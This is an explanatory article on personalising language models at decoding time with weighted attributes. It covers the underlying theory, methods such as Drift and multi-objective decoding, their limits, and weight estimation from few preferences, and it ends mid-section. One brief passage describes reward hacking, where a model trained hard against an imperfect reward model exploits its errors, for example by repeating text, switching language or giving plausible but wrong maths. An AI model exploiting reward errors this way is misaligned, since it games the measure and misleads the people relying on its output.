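# Personalising a language model at decoding time with weighted combinations of attributes

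## What it means to steer a model with a user's attribute weights

Decoding-time personalisation adapts a language model's answers to one person as the model generates them, without retraining. In the simplest version, a short list of numbers, the user weight vector p, describes the user. Each number is an attribute weight, which measures how much the user wants an attribute, a named property of style or content such as concise, technical or humorous. A positive weight means the user wants more of the attribute, a negative weight means they want less, and zero means they don't care.

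Suppose Ana and Ben ask the same model why bread rises. Ana's weight vector for the attributes concise, technical and humorous is p = (0.8, −0.6, 0), and Ben's is p = (−0.5, 0.8, 0.3). Ana might get one sentence saying that yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off gas, which the dough traps in bubbles. Ben might get a long paragraph explaining that amylase enzymes cut starch into maltose, yeast ferments the maltose into carbon dioxide and ethanol, and a network of gluten holds the gas, with a joke at the end about what the oven does to the yeast. Both answers give the same underlying explanation, and the model's parameters are the same for both. The answers differ only because the software computes a correction from p and applies it at each step of generation.

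The simplest way to serve Ben is to compute a separate adjustment for each of the three attributes and add them up. This works if the combination is additive, meaning each attribute has the same effect regardless of the others. Any part of the joint effect that the sum misses is an interaction. For example, a joke that suits a chatty answer may be wrong for a technical one. Whether a list of weights describes a user well enough depends on how large these interactions are and when they spoil the result.

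### Tokens, logits and activations

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

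Suppose the only candidates to follow "Bread rises because of" are "yeast" with a logit of 2, "fermentation" with 1 and "gas" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If steering adds 1.5 to the logit of "fermentation", the probabilities become 36%, 59% and 5%, so the more technical word is now the most likely. Adding 1.5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Even an attribute that describes a whole answer, like concise, has to act through the logits of individual tokens, for instance by raising the logit of the token that ends the answer.

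A developer can also shift the logits by adding text. A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation, and one word in it can change the output. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's probabilities under "You are an AI assistant" and "You are an emotional AI assistant", and uses the difference to measure the "emotional" attribute.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, often dozens, to produce logits. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The model computes new activations for each text, while its parameters stay fixed after training.

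### From choices to rewards

Most of what developers know about people's preferences comes from choices. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which answer the user preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and suggested checking a current source. This pair alone can't show whether the user preferred that answer for its accuracy, length or caution, so a method has to look for what several of a user's choices have in common. Kim and colleagues typically work from a few dozen choices.

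The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the better answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Lambert (2025) notes in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward leaves these predictions unchanged. We can therefore infer from choices how much better one answer is than another, but not how good either is on its own.

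Developers can't observe r directly, so they fit a reward model to the recorded choices. Typically they take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to score the preferred answers higher. In the simplest case, described by Liu and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If those features are scores for attributes such as concise and technical, the fitted coefficients are a user weight vector.

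Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for moving away from where it started:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the new model's probability distribution over answers and π_base is the original model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new model, of the log of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. In the bread example, the push of 1.5 on "fermentation" produces a KL of about 0.27 for that single token.

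The penalty is there because the reward model only roughly represents people's preferences, and a language model trained hard against it will eventually exploit its errors. Lambert's examples of this are repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. The number β controls how strongly the penalty discourages departures from the base model. A smaller β allows a larger departure, so 1/β works as the overall steering strength.

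This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), normally pools many people's choices into one reward model, which suits an average annotator. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that models trained this way tend to give verbose answers, which don't suit Ana.

### Why not train a model for each user, or just ask

Kim and colleagues consider it impractical to repeat the whole RLHF process for every user, because it needs thousands of annotated examples, which no single person will supply, and because maintaining a separate large model per person is computationally infeasible. Training models in advance for a fixed set of weightings doesn't help much either. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that there are often fewer than five objectives but unlimited ways to weigh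 them. A coarse grid of weightings would leave gaps, and Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups* that a minor change in preference can require a significantly different model.

The storage part of this argument has weakened. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to a shared model, can be stored and switched efficiently for millions of users. It also predicts that the best systems will be hybrids that use prompts for the immediate context and training for stable long-term preferences.

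The shortage of data is harder to overcome. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the practical limits of training-based personalisation, along with overfitting to one user's patterns and needing more computation than prompting. Kim and colleagues count an average of 19.5 examples per user in PRISM. Even a small adapter usually has far more adjustable parameters than that, so it can fit twenty choices perfectly and still predict the twenty-first badly. A handful of attribute weights is much less likely to overfit in this way. This seems the best reason for describing users by weights, and it would still apply if storage and computing were free.

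Another option is to rely on preferences that users declare, as Jang and colleagues do. But Kim and colleagues think most users struggle to express complex preferences, and cite psychological work from 1977 and 2001 in support. Lambert similarly writes of the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences".

Anyone can ask a model to "keep it short", but it is much harder to say how short, or how much technical detail one would give up for brevity, and a weight vector consists of those quantities. Choosing the better of two finished answers is easier. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about paid annotators, who often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

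### Three places to combine attributes

Once the weights exist, the software has to apply them somewhere: to the output logits, to the internal activations or to the parameters.

Methods that work on the logits compute, at each step, how much each attribute would raise or lower every candidate token's logit, multiply those changes by the user's weights and add the total to the model's own logits. The changes add up for that token because they are made after the last layer, with only softmax to follow. The chosen token then becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next logits, so the attributes' effects may not add up over a whole answer. These methods can work with access to the output scores alone, though they usually have to run a model several times per token.

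Working on the activations means adding a steering vector partway through the network, with a steering strength α. The vector is a direction in the activations that brings out an attribute. This takes little compute but requires access to the model's internal states. The later layers also transform their inputs non-linearly, so adding two steering vectors may not produce the sum of their separate effects, even on the next token. *T-POP* (2025) groups changes to outputs and changes to internal states together as lightweight adaptation of a frozen model, and only these two approaches count as steering at decoding time.

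Merging parameters is a useful contrast because it also uses a weighted sum. Rame and colleagues fine-tune a separate copy of one pretrained network for each reward, then average the copies' parameters using coefficients that reflect the user's priorities. It is a little surprising that the averaged model works. They attribute this to the shared starting point, which keeps the copies close enough for their averages to perform well. Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch. With LLaMA-7B and two rewards for summaries, the merged models offered nearly the same range of trade-offs as models trained separately for each mixture, though they did slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts.

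Jang and colleagues applied the idea to style. They trained one model for each of six preferences, arranged in three opposed pairs (elementary or expert, concise or informative, friendly or unfriendly), and merged them to serve all eight combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, merging had the highest average win rate of the six methods they compared, at 55.2%. With human judges, it came second at 55.3%, behind a single model trained on all eight combinations at once, at 58.7%. Merging needs less new training as preferences are added. To add "sassy" and "sarcastic", they had to train only two more models, whereas the single-model method required training again on all sixteen combinations.

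Still, merging requires a training run for each new attribute, while a method that measures attributes by prompting needs only a new adjective. Shi and colleagues also proved that, under the usual KL penalty, the best model for a given weighting may not be one of the merged models. When they weighted three objectives equally for an assistant model, combining the outputs of the separately trained models earned 12.8% more reward than merging their parameters. Their method also needs a trained model for each objective, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of combining outputs rather than parameters.

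### History: 2019 to 2021

Early work on steering at decoding time focused on single attributes such as topic, sentiment and toxicity, with no particular user in mind. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), attached tiny classifiers to GPT-2 and used their gradients to adjust the model's activations at every token. Human judges found 47% of the steered passages on topic, against 11% without steering. Most of the experiments steered one attribute at a time, but some samples combined politics with positive or negative sentiment. PPLM was slow, at about 3.1 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, cut this to under 0.1 seconds by steering the model's output instead of its activations. They used a small model and Bayes' rule to score each candidate token by comparing its probability under a desired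 attribute and under the opposite attribute. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained one small model on text with the desired attribute (the expert) and another on text with the undesired one (the anti-expert). They multiplied the difference between the two models' logits by a steering strength and added the result to the main model's logits. With a strength of 2, the share of prompts for which GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 13%. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 available only through an interface that showed the top 100 tokens. Liu and colleagues noted in a footnote that the formula could include several experts and anti-experts, but they did not try this.

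## Theory: how weighted attributes become a sum of logits

Adding up the logit changes of several attributes may look like a convenient shortcut. In fact it follows, with one approximation, from the KL-penalised objective described above, provided that the user's reward is itself a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = p₁r₁(x, y) + p₂r₂(x, y) + … + p_k r_k(x, y)

Here r_i measures how strongly answer y to prompt x shows attribute i, and p_i is the user's weight for that attribute. This step introduces the assumption that the weighted attribute scores can be added together.

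### The best policy for a given reward

A policy is a probability distribution over answers, and we want the policy π that maximises the KL-penalised objective. Written out, that objective is the sum over all answers of

π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_base(y))]

with the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. Kim and colleagues solve it with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

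r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_base(y)) − β − λ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every answer, so log(π(y) / π_base(y)) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the closed form:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives Ana a short answer 20% of the time and a long one 80% of the time, and the short answer's reward is 1 higher. With β = 0.5, the odds of a short answer grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 65%. With β = 1, it rises only to 40%.

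Every other policy does worse than π*. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) shows that the loss is exactly β times the policy's KL divergence from π*. We can therefore measure the harm any approximation does by how far it moves the distribution from π*.

The weighted sum now sits inside an exponential, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

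π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(p₁r₁/β) · exp(p₂r₂/β) · … · exp(p_k r_k/β)

Each attribute multiplies the probability by one factor, which adds one term to the log-probability. If the true reward also included an interaction between two attributes, such as a penalty for jokes in technical answers, the product would need another factor that depends on both.

### Replacing rewards with attribute log-ratios

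Nobody has a ready-made reward function for "formal". Kim and colleagues get around this by running the closed form backwards. Take a model's distribution under a neutral prompt, π₀, and its distribution under a prompt asking for attribute i, π_i. Then π_i is exactly the best policy, with β = 1 and π₀ as the base, for the reward

r_i(x, y) = log(π_i(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

This is the attribute log-ratio. A system prompt therefore defines a reward without any training, and because the reward depends only on the text, a small model can compute it for a large one.

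The algebra doesn't guarantee that this reward measures what a user means by "formal". If the model also writes longer answers when a prompt asks it to be formal, the log-ratio rewards length too. Kim and colleagues concede that their prompts may fail to capture some attributes, though they expect the unreliable ones to receive small weights and drop out.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Applying each token's share as the model writes gives Drift's decoding rule:

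h = h_LLM + (1/β) Σ p_i (h_i − h₀)

Here h_LLM is the large model's list of logits for the next token, h_i is the small model's list under the prompt for attribute i, and h₀ is the small model's list under the neutral prompt. Logits can replace log-probabilities because the two differ by a constant that softmax cancels. The two models must use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so that each position in their lists refers to the same token.

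Kim and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a 1-billion-parameter one, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma with a 2-billion-parameter one. They set β to 0.5 and kept the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative, from a pool of about 40. Generating each token therefore takes one run of the large model and eight of the small one.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks whether dough needs to rest, and the only candidates for the first token are "Yes", "Certainly" and "Yep". The user's weights are 0.8 for formal and 0.6 for concise, and β is 0.5. For "Certainly", the formal difference is 0.9 and the concise difference is −0.6, so the push is (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.72.

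| Token | Model's logit | Formal difference | Concise difference | Push | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 2.44 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Certainly | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Yep | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

"Yep" is the most concise of the three, but its informality lowers its score more than its brevity raises it. "Yes" is still the most likely token because the large model already gave it a much higher probability than the other two. At β = 0.1, the same weights would make "Certainly" the most likely token, at 60%.

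These pushes can be stronger than a prompt. If the large and small models were the same model, running under the neutral prompt, a single attribute with p_i/β = 1 would exactly reproduce the effect of the attribute prompt. Here the coefficients are 1.6 for formal and 1.2 for concise, so the rule extrapolates beyond what either prompt produces on its own.

### Combining trained models

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), the method of Shi and colleagues, reaches nearly the same formula from models trained for each objective. Each model π_i starts from a shared reference model π_ref and learns one reward R_i under the usual KL penalty, so by the closed form it is proportional to π_ref · exp(R_i/β). Raise each model's probability to the power w_i, with weights that add up to 1, and multiply:

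π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · … · π_M^w_M ∝ π_ref · exp(Σ w_i R_i / β)

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted reward. The rule takes the weighted average of the models' logits, which can be computed without knowing the rewards or β. Shi and colleagues pick the highest-scoring token at each step rather than sampling one.

They also sketch a version that steers a large model with small trained ones by adding Σ w_i (h_i − h₀) to the large model's logits, where h₀ comes from the small model before training. This is Drift's rule with w_i in place of p_i/β. The two methods differ mainly in where the attribute models come from.

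MOD also covers other penalties than the KL divergence. Shi and colleagues consider f-divergences, which measure the distance from the reference model by averaging f(π/π_ref) over the reference model's answers, for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The usual KL penalty has f(u) = u log u. If f′ is the slope of f, the general rule scores an answer by

π_ref · (f′)⁻¹( Σ w_i f′(π_i / π_ref) )

For the usual KL penalty, this reduces to the weighted geometric mean above. For the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions, it becomes a weighted harmonic mean, which penalises disagreement between models more. If two equally weighted models give a token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the token's score before normalising is 0.20 under the geometric mean and 0.16 under the harmonic mean.

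A penalty works only if the slope of f is undefined at zero, as it is for log u, which stops a model from ruling out any answer completely. Shi and colleagues prove that without this property, no method that uses only the trained models can guarantee a good compromise. Their example has no penalty and four possible answers. The first answer scores 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second, the second scores the reverse, the third scores ½ on both, and the fourth scores 0 on both. Each trained model always gives the answer that scores highest on its own objective, so both models assign zero probability to the third and fourth answers, and their outputs can't be used to distinguish the good compromise from the useless answer.

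### What MOD's theorems guarantee

The main theorem states that the whole answer with the highest combined score is the most probable one under the reference model among all answers whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. With the KL penalty, this follows because the combined score is log π_ref plus reward/β. If another answer had at least as much reward as the top-scoring answer and a higher reference probability, its score would be higher, which is a contradiction.

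The user can't set the threshold, and the theorem assumes that each model is perfectly trained and that the software finds the best whole answer. A further theorem relaxes the assumption about training. If every model's log-probability for every answer is within L of the ideal, and the ideal and actual models all stay within a KL divergence of C from the reference, the loss is at most 2·exp(C)·L. L applies to whole answers, so an error of 0.01 per token could add up to 5 over 500 tokens.

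Shi and colleagues proved that merging parameters can miss the best policy, and a toy network shows why. Suppose the network has one parameter θ and gives three answers the logits θ, θ² and 0. One objective's model has θ = 0, with logits (0, 0, 0), and the other's has θ = 1, with logits (1, 1, 0). With equal weights, the best policy has logits (0.5, 0.5, 0). Merging produces some θ between 0 and 1, but no such θ makes both θ and θ² equal to 0.5.

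Their example uses an attention layer, whose output depends on the product of two matrices. Flipping the signs of both matrices leaves the product unchanged, but averaging the flipped matrices with the originals gives zero. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, however, merging and MOD are identical. The theorem shows only that bad cases exist, so it is compatible with Rame and colleagues' good results.

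### Language Model Arithmetic

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, had already justified sums of this kind without mentioning rewards. They look for the next-token distribution P that minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences, Σ λ_i KL(P ‖ Q_i), to several models or prompts Q_i. The solution is

P = softmax( Σ λ_i log Q_i / Σ λ_i )

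A positive λ_i pulls P towards Q_i and a negative one pushes it away. Drift's rule fits this pattern, with coefficient 1 for the large model, p_i/β for each attribute prompt, and −Σ_i p_i/β for the neutral prompt. These coefficients add up to 1, so dividing by their sum changes nothing.

One of their formulas, 2M_formal − M, extrapolates as described above. When asked for something interesting about pandas, Llama 2 with an ordinary formal prompt began by calling them "fascinating creatures", while with the formula it addressed the "user" and gave the scientific name Ailuropoda melanoleuca.

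To test how finely the weights control the text, Dekoninck and colleagues varied one weight at a time in two formulas, ran each setting on 1,000 tasks, and scored the results with automatic classifiers. The scores for most attributes rose almost linearly with their relative weight. The exception was "sports", whose formula included a deliberate counterweight. This is good evidence that changing a weight gives graded control over its attribute. It is a weaker test of additivity because the other weights stayed at 1. Detecting an interaction would require changing a second weight and checking whether the slope for the first attribute changed.

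They also found a case where the sum fails. Suppose a token has probability 0.5 under an "alien" prompt but 0.001 under a "human" one. An equally weighted combination scores it at about 0.02, below any token that has probability 0.2 under both. Their union operator takes the larger of the two probabilities for each token, so the alien token scores 0.5. When they asked the model what a UFO is, the sum of the two prompts produced an answer that sounded mostly human, while the union's answer included a greeting to a "fellow human" and a claim to come from a numbered Earth.

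The union also helps remove an attribute, because it can limit the change to tokens that the unwanted prompt makes more likely. In replies to toxic 4chan posts, ordinary subtraction of a toxic prompt from Llama-2-13b lowered the average toxicity score from 0.288 to 0.208. Subtracting the union lowered it to 0.201 and produced text that was more predictable under the original model. But GPT-4 judged the union's replies better in only 40% of comparisons and worse in 38%, with the rest tied, so the practical gain on this model was small.

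Adding logits favours answers that are probable under both a concise model and a technical one. If the two models' probabilities over whole answers were averaged instead, Ben would get a concise answer half the time and a technical answer the other half.

### Combining tokens is not the same as combining answers

Dekoninck and colleagues' theorem gives the best compromise for the next token. The closed form applies to whole answers, and its normaliser Z(x) sums over every possible answer, which is too many to compute. Drift and MOD avoid computing Z(x) by working one token at a time, but this changes the result.

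Suppose two equally weighted models, or experts, each give A and B a probability of 0.5 as the first token. They agree completely on what follows A, but after B one expert gives the two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The token-level rule gives A a probability of 0.5 because it uses only the first-step probabilities, which are the same for both experts.

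To score a whole answer, we multiply the square roots of the probabilities the experts give it. The answers starting with A score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in total. The two answers starting with B each score 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.15, for a total of 0.3. Dividing by the combined total of 0.8 gives A a probability of 0.625. The response-level rule favours A because, whichever token follows B, one expert gives it a low probability. B might be an opening such as "Funny story:", after which a humorous prompt and a formal prompt make very different words likely.

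The same problem had already come up in reinforcement learning, in work on controlling simulated bodies. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) studied the sum of the value estimates of two separately learned skills. The sum is too optimistic because it assumes that the best future for each skill can happen at the same time. They derived the exact correction, an accumulated measure of how much the two policies will disagree later. In the example, the correction is 0 for A and −log 0.6, or about 0.51, for B. Subtracting it from B's logit gives A a probability of exactly 0.625.

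Hunt and colleagues had to train a network to estimate this correction, and they warn that estimating it gets much harder with more than two skills, which is discouraging for a user with seven attributes. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the sum is exact for a single step and that the error grows with the number of steps, which can reach hundreds in a written answer.

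Token-level and response-level scores also differ on real text. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined two GPT-2 prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find physicists who were also authors. It scored 200 generated completions by both rules. Compared with the response-level score, the token-level score was too high for "a great guy" and too low for "Carl Sagan". An opening like "a" is fairly likely under both prompts, so the token-level rule favours it without accounting for what follows.

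The prompt "My favorite physicist and author is" served as a check. Its probabilities correlated at 0.96 with the response-level scores and at only 0.09 with the token-level ones. This was one pair of prompts on an old, small model, and two nouns are harder to combine than two styles. Still, the failure looks like the safe, generic phrasing a user might notice in practice, which fits every attribute a little.

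### Correcting the difference by sampling

Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many partial answers in parallel and keeps a weight for each. At every step, it extends each partial answer by one token and multiplies its weight by the sum of the unnormalised combined token scores. From time to time, it copies the partial answers with high weights and drops those with low ones.

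In the example, about 500 of 1,000 partial answers would start with A and 500 with B. At the next token, the combined scores add up to 1 after A and 0.6 after B, so the total weights become 500 and 300, which again gives A a 0.625 share. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to language models, and Shi and colleagues cite it as a likely remedy for MOD's token-by-token approximation.

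As the number of partial answers increases, the output converges to the true response-level combination. For rules based on agreement, such as the product, Chan and colleagues found that closer approximations were mostly more accurate on the tasks. These tasks included database queries, arithmetic and sorting words, so users might not notice a similar improvement in style.

Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction applied to finished answers. The software generates an answer with the token-level rule and records ρ, the product of each step's total before normalising. It then generates a second answer and switches to it with probability min(1, ρ_new/ρ_old), repeating this for as many candidates as the compute budget allows. In the example, A's probability rises from 0.5 with one candidate to 0.60 with two and 0.62 with three. The more familiar method, which draws one candidate at random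 in proportion to ρ, reaches only 0.56 with two. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that switching is never worse than this method for any number of candidates.

They state the result for positive weights that add up to 1, as in MOD. But the proof requires only a way to generate candidates and a positive ρ for each, so it should also cover Drift's rule, even with negative attribute weights. On small artificial problems, where they could compute everything exactly, adding just a second candidate removed about 70–95% of the average error.

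Those problems were at most ten tokens long, and length is the main obstacle. If an answer contains many independent forks like the one in the example, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of forks. In Kurennoy and colleagues' version, where the experts give the first token probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8, 100 forks need about 25 candidates and 500 need about ten million. Sequential Monte Carlo should handle long answers better because it drops weak openings early, but on the short problems switching usually came closer to the target for the same amount of computation.

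Kurennoy and colleagues show that when the models are close to each other, the token-level rule's error, measured as a KL divergence, shrinks with the fourth power of the distance between them, so halving the distance cuts the error by a factor of about 16. Mild steering between similar styles may therefore need no correction. The error matters most for long answers under strong, conflicting attributes, where choosing among finished candidates is also least practical.

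## Theory: estimating a user's weights from a few choices

All the decoding rules above assume that the user's weight vector p is known. Drift estimates p from a few dozen preference pairs without any training. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, so it is easy to see what it leaves out.

### Adding up score gaps

Kim and colleagues begin with a library of 41 attributes, each defined by a small change to the system prompt "You are an AI assistant". Some concern style or tone (formal, concise, humorous, old-fashioned English, internet slang), while others concern expertise (engineering, sociology) or values (utilitarian, eco-friendly). A few are traits that hardly anyone would request, such as being sycophantic or fond of conspiracy theories, but these can be useful with a negative weight.

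An answer's score for an attribute is its attribute log-ratio. Suppose Ana prefers a short answer to a long one. The short answer has a log-probability of −40 under the neutral prompt and −37 under the concise prompt, so its concise score is 3. The long answer has a log-probability of −150 under the neutral prompt and −151 under the concise prompt, so its score is −1. The gap for this pair is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, 3 − (−1) = 4.

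Drift computes this gap for every attribute and every pair. A model can compute the probability of a finished answer in a single pass, so fifty pairs take 50 × 2 × 42 = 4,200 passes through the small model, counting the neutral prompt. Drift then chooses the p that maximises the total weighted gap:

Σ_j Σ_i p_i d_ij, subject to Σ_i p_i² = 1

Here d_ij is the gap for attribute i in pair j. Without the constraint, larger weights would always give a larger total. Kim and colleagues call this a quadratic program, but it doesn't need a solver. Let g_i be the sum of attribute i's gaps over all pairs. The total is then the dot product of p and g. For a p of fixed length, this is largest when p points in the same direction as g, so the solution is g divided by its length. If Ana's gaps add up to 6 for concise, −3 for technical and 2 for humorous, g has length 7 and p = (0.86, −0.43, 0.29).

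To update p after a new choice, the software adds that pair's gaps to the totals and rescales. The gaps are also easy to interpret. One PRISM participant, who reported using language models only to learn languages, had an average gap of 1.46 for concise, −1.19 for old-fashioned English and −1.09 for proverbs. Kim and colleagues point out that old-fashioned English and proverbs could hinder a learner.

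Scoring 41 attributes once is cheap, but using them all in generation would slow down every token, which is why Drift keeps only seven.

Rescaling p to length one removes information about how strong a user's preferences are. Someone who chose at random would still have a nonzero g, and their p would be the same length as that of someone with firm, consistent tastes. Since β is 0.5 for everyone, the software would steer the random chooser's answers just as strongly, but in an arbitrary direction.

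### Where the derivation fails

Kim and colleagues derive their objective from the Bradley–Terry model. If we leave out the constant β, the probability of one recorded choice is σ(Σ_i p_i d_i), where σ is the logistic function. Because σ is an increasing function, the p that maximises this probability also maximises the sum, so we can drop σ.

This is correct for one pair. For several pairs, the model's probability for all the choices together is a product, and its logarithm is

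Σ_j log σ(Σ_i p_i d_ij)

Each term levels off as its pair becomes well explained, so maximising this is no longer the same as maximising the plain total.

Suppose Ben makes two choices. In the first, the preferred answer scores 5 higher on technical and the same on humorous. In the second, the preferred answer scores 1 lower on technical and 1 higher on humorous. The gaps add up to (4, 1), so Drift gives p = (0.97, 0.24). These weights give Ben's first choice a probability of 99% but his second only 33%, so they predict the second wrongly. The vector (0.6, 0.8) has the same length and gives the choices probabilities of 95% and 55%. It makes the two choices together more likely (0.52 against 0.32), but Drift doesn't select it because its total weighted gap is lower (3.2 against 4.1).

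Pairs with very large gaps can therefore dominate the estimate. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so these will often be pairs of long answers. Length can also distort the scores. A prompt for proverbs probably makes every ordinary token slightly less likely, so the longer answer would get the lower proverb score even if neither contains a proverb.

Drift's weights also depend on the scale of each attribute's scores. If all the scores for one attribute doubled, Drift would double its weight relative to the others, and its contribution to the reward would grow fourfold relative to theirs. Ordinary logistic regression would halve the weight and make the same predictions. Prompts that change the text drastically, like the one for internet slang, may therefore have more influence in Drift than users' preferences justify.

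*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) drops the logistic function in the same way, but it chooses a separate set of attributes for each preference pair, and dropping the function is valid in that case.

Drift's estimate still makes sense as an approximation. For small z, log σ(z) is close to −log 2 + z/2, so g is the direction in which the likelihood rises fastest as the weights move away from zero. Logistic regression on the gaps also approaches this direction when a strong penalty keeps all its weights small. In effect, Drift is very heavily regularised logistic regression, rescaled to length one. Heavy regularisation is reasonable with 41 attributes and perhaps 40 choices, and this may help explain why Drift predicted choices better than reward models trained on the same few examples.

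### Counting one preference twice

The plain sum also doesn't account for correlation between attributes. Each attribute's total depends only on its own gaps, so the totals don't show whether two attributes reflect the same preference. Yu and colleagues, whose attribute design follows Drift's, give "direct" and "concise" as an example of attributes that can be correlated.

Suppose a user chooses between two answers 40 times. In 20 pairs, one answer scores 1 higher on concise and the answers are equally humorous, and the user picks the more concise answer 15 times. In the other 20, one answer scores 1 higher on humorous and the answers are equally concise, and the user picks the more humorous answer 15 times. The two preferences are equally strong. For each attribute, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, summed over all pairs, is 15 − 5 = 10.

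If the library also contains "direct", and its scores are always identical to those for concise, its gaps also add up to 10. Logistic regression on the gaps has to match a 75% chance for each kind of pair, so the weight for humorous and the combined weight for concise and direct must both be log 3, or 1.10. A light penalty on large weights splits the combined weight evenly between concise and direct.

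| Method | Direct | Concise | Humorous | Brevity relative to humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, without direct | – | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Drift, with direct | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2 |
| Logistic regression on gaps, with direct | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1 |

Adding the redundant attribute "direct" to the library has doubled the importance of brevity in Drift, though the user's choices are the same. This can reverse a prediction. Suppose one new answer scores 1 higher on concise and the other scores 1.5 higher on humorous. Drift would predict that the user prefers the humorous answer, but adding "direct" switches the prediction to the concise one. The two near-identical prompts would also steer the output towards brevity twice during generation.

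In Drift's library, "direct" and "concise" overlap only partially, because the "direct" prompt asks for a firm and directive tone, and a firm answer can be long. But if direct answers tend to be concise, a user who likes concise answers and doesn't care about directness will still get a positive weight for both. Near-duplicates may also fill several of the seven places available for generation and displace another attribute the user cares about.

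Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing attributes one at a time. They judge each candidate by how much it improves the fit when added to a prompt that already contains the attributes chosen so far. Once the prompt includes "concise", adding "direct" should change the probabilities less, so "direct" is less likely to be chosen.

Logistic regression handles overlap by estimating all the weights together, but this takes data, since 41 attributes form 820 pairs that might be correlated. If a user has made no more choices than there are attributes, regression without a penalty can almost always fit every choice perfectly, and it can keep improving the fit by increasing the weights without limit. When two attributes are nearly identical, the data determine their combined weight but barely constrain how it is divided, so one may get +3 and the other −2. These weights might predict well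 but could be bad for steering, because the software would amplify small and perhaps accidental differences between two similar prompts.

### The comparison with logistic regression

Kim and colleagues compared Drift with a form of logistic regression on one PRISM participant's choices. They found the regression highly unstable and less accurate when there were few examples. However, they labelled every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, then used the regression to predict each answer's label from that answer's scores alone.

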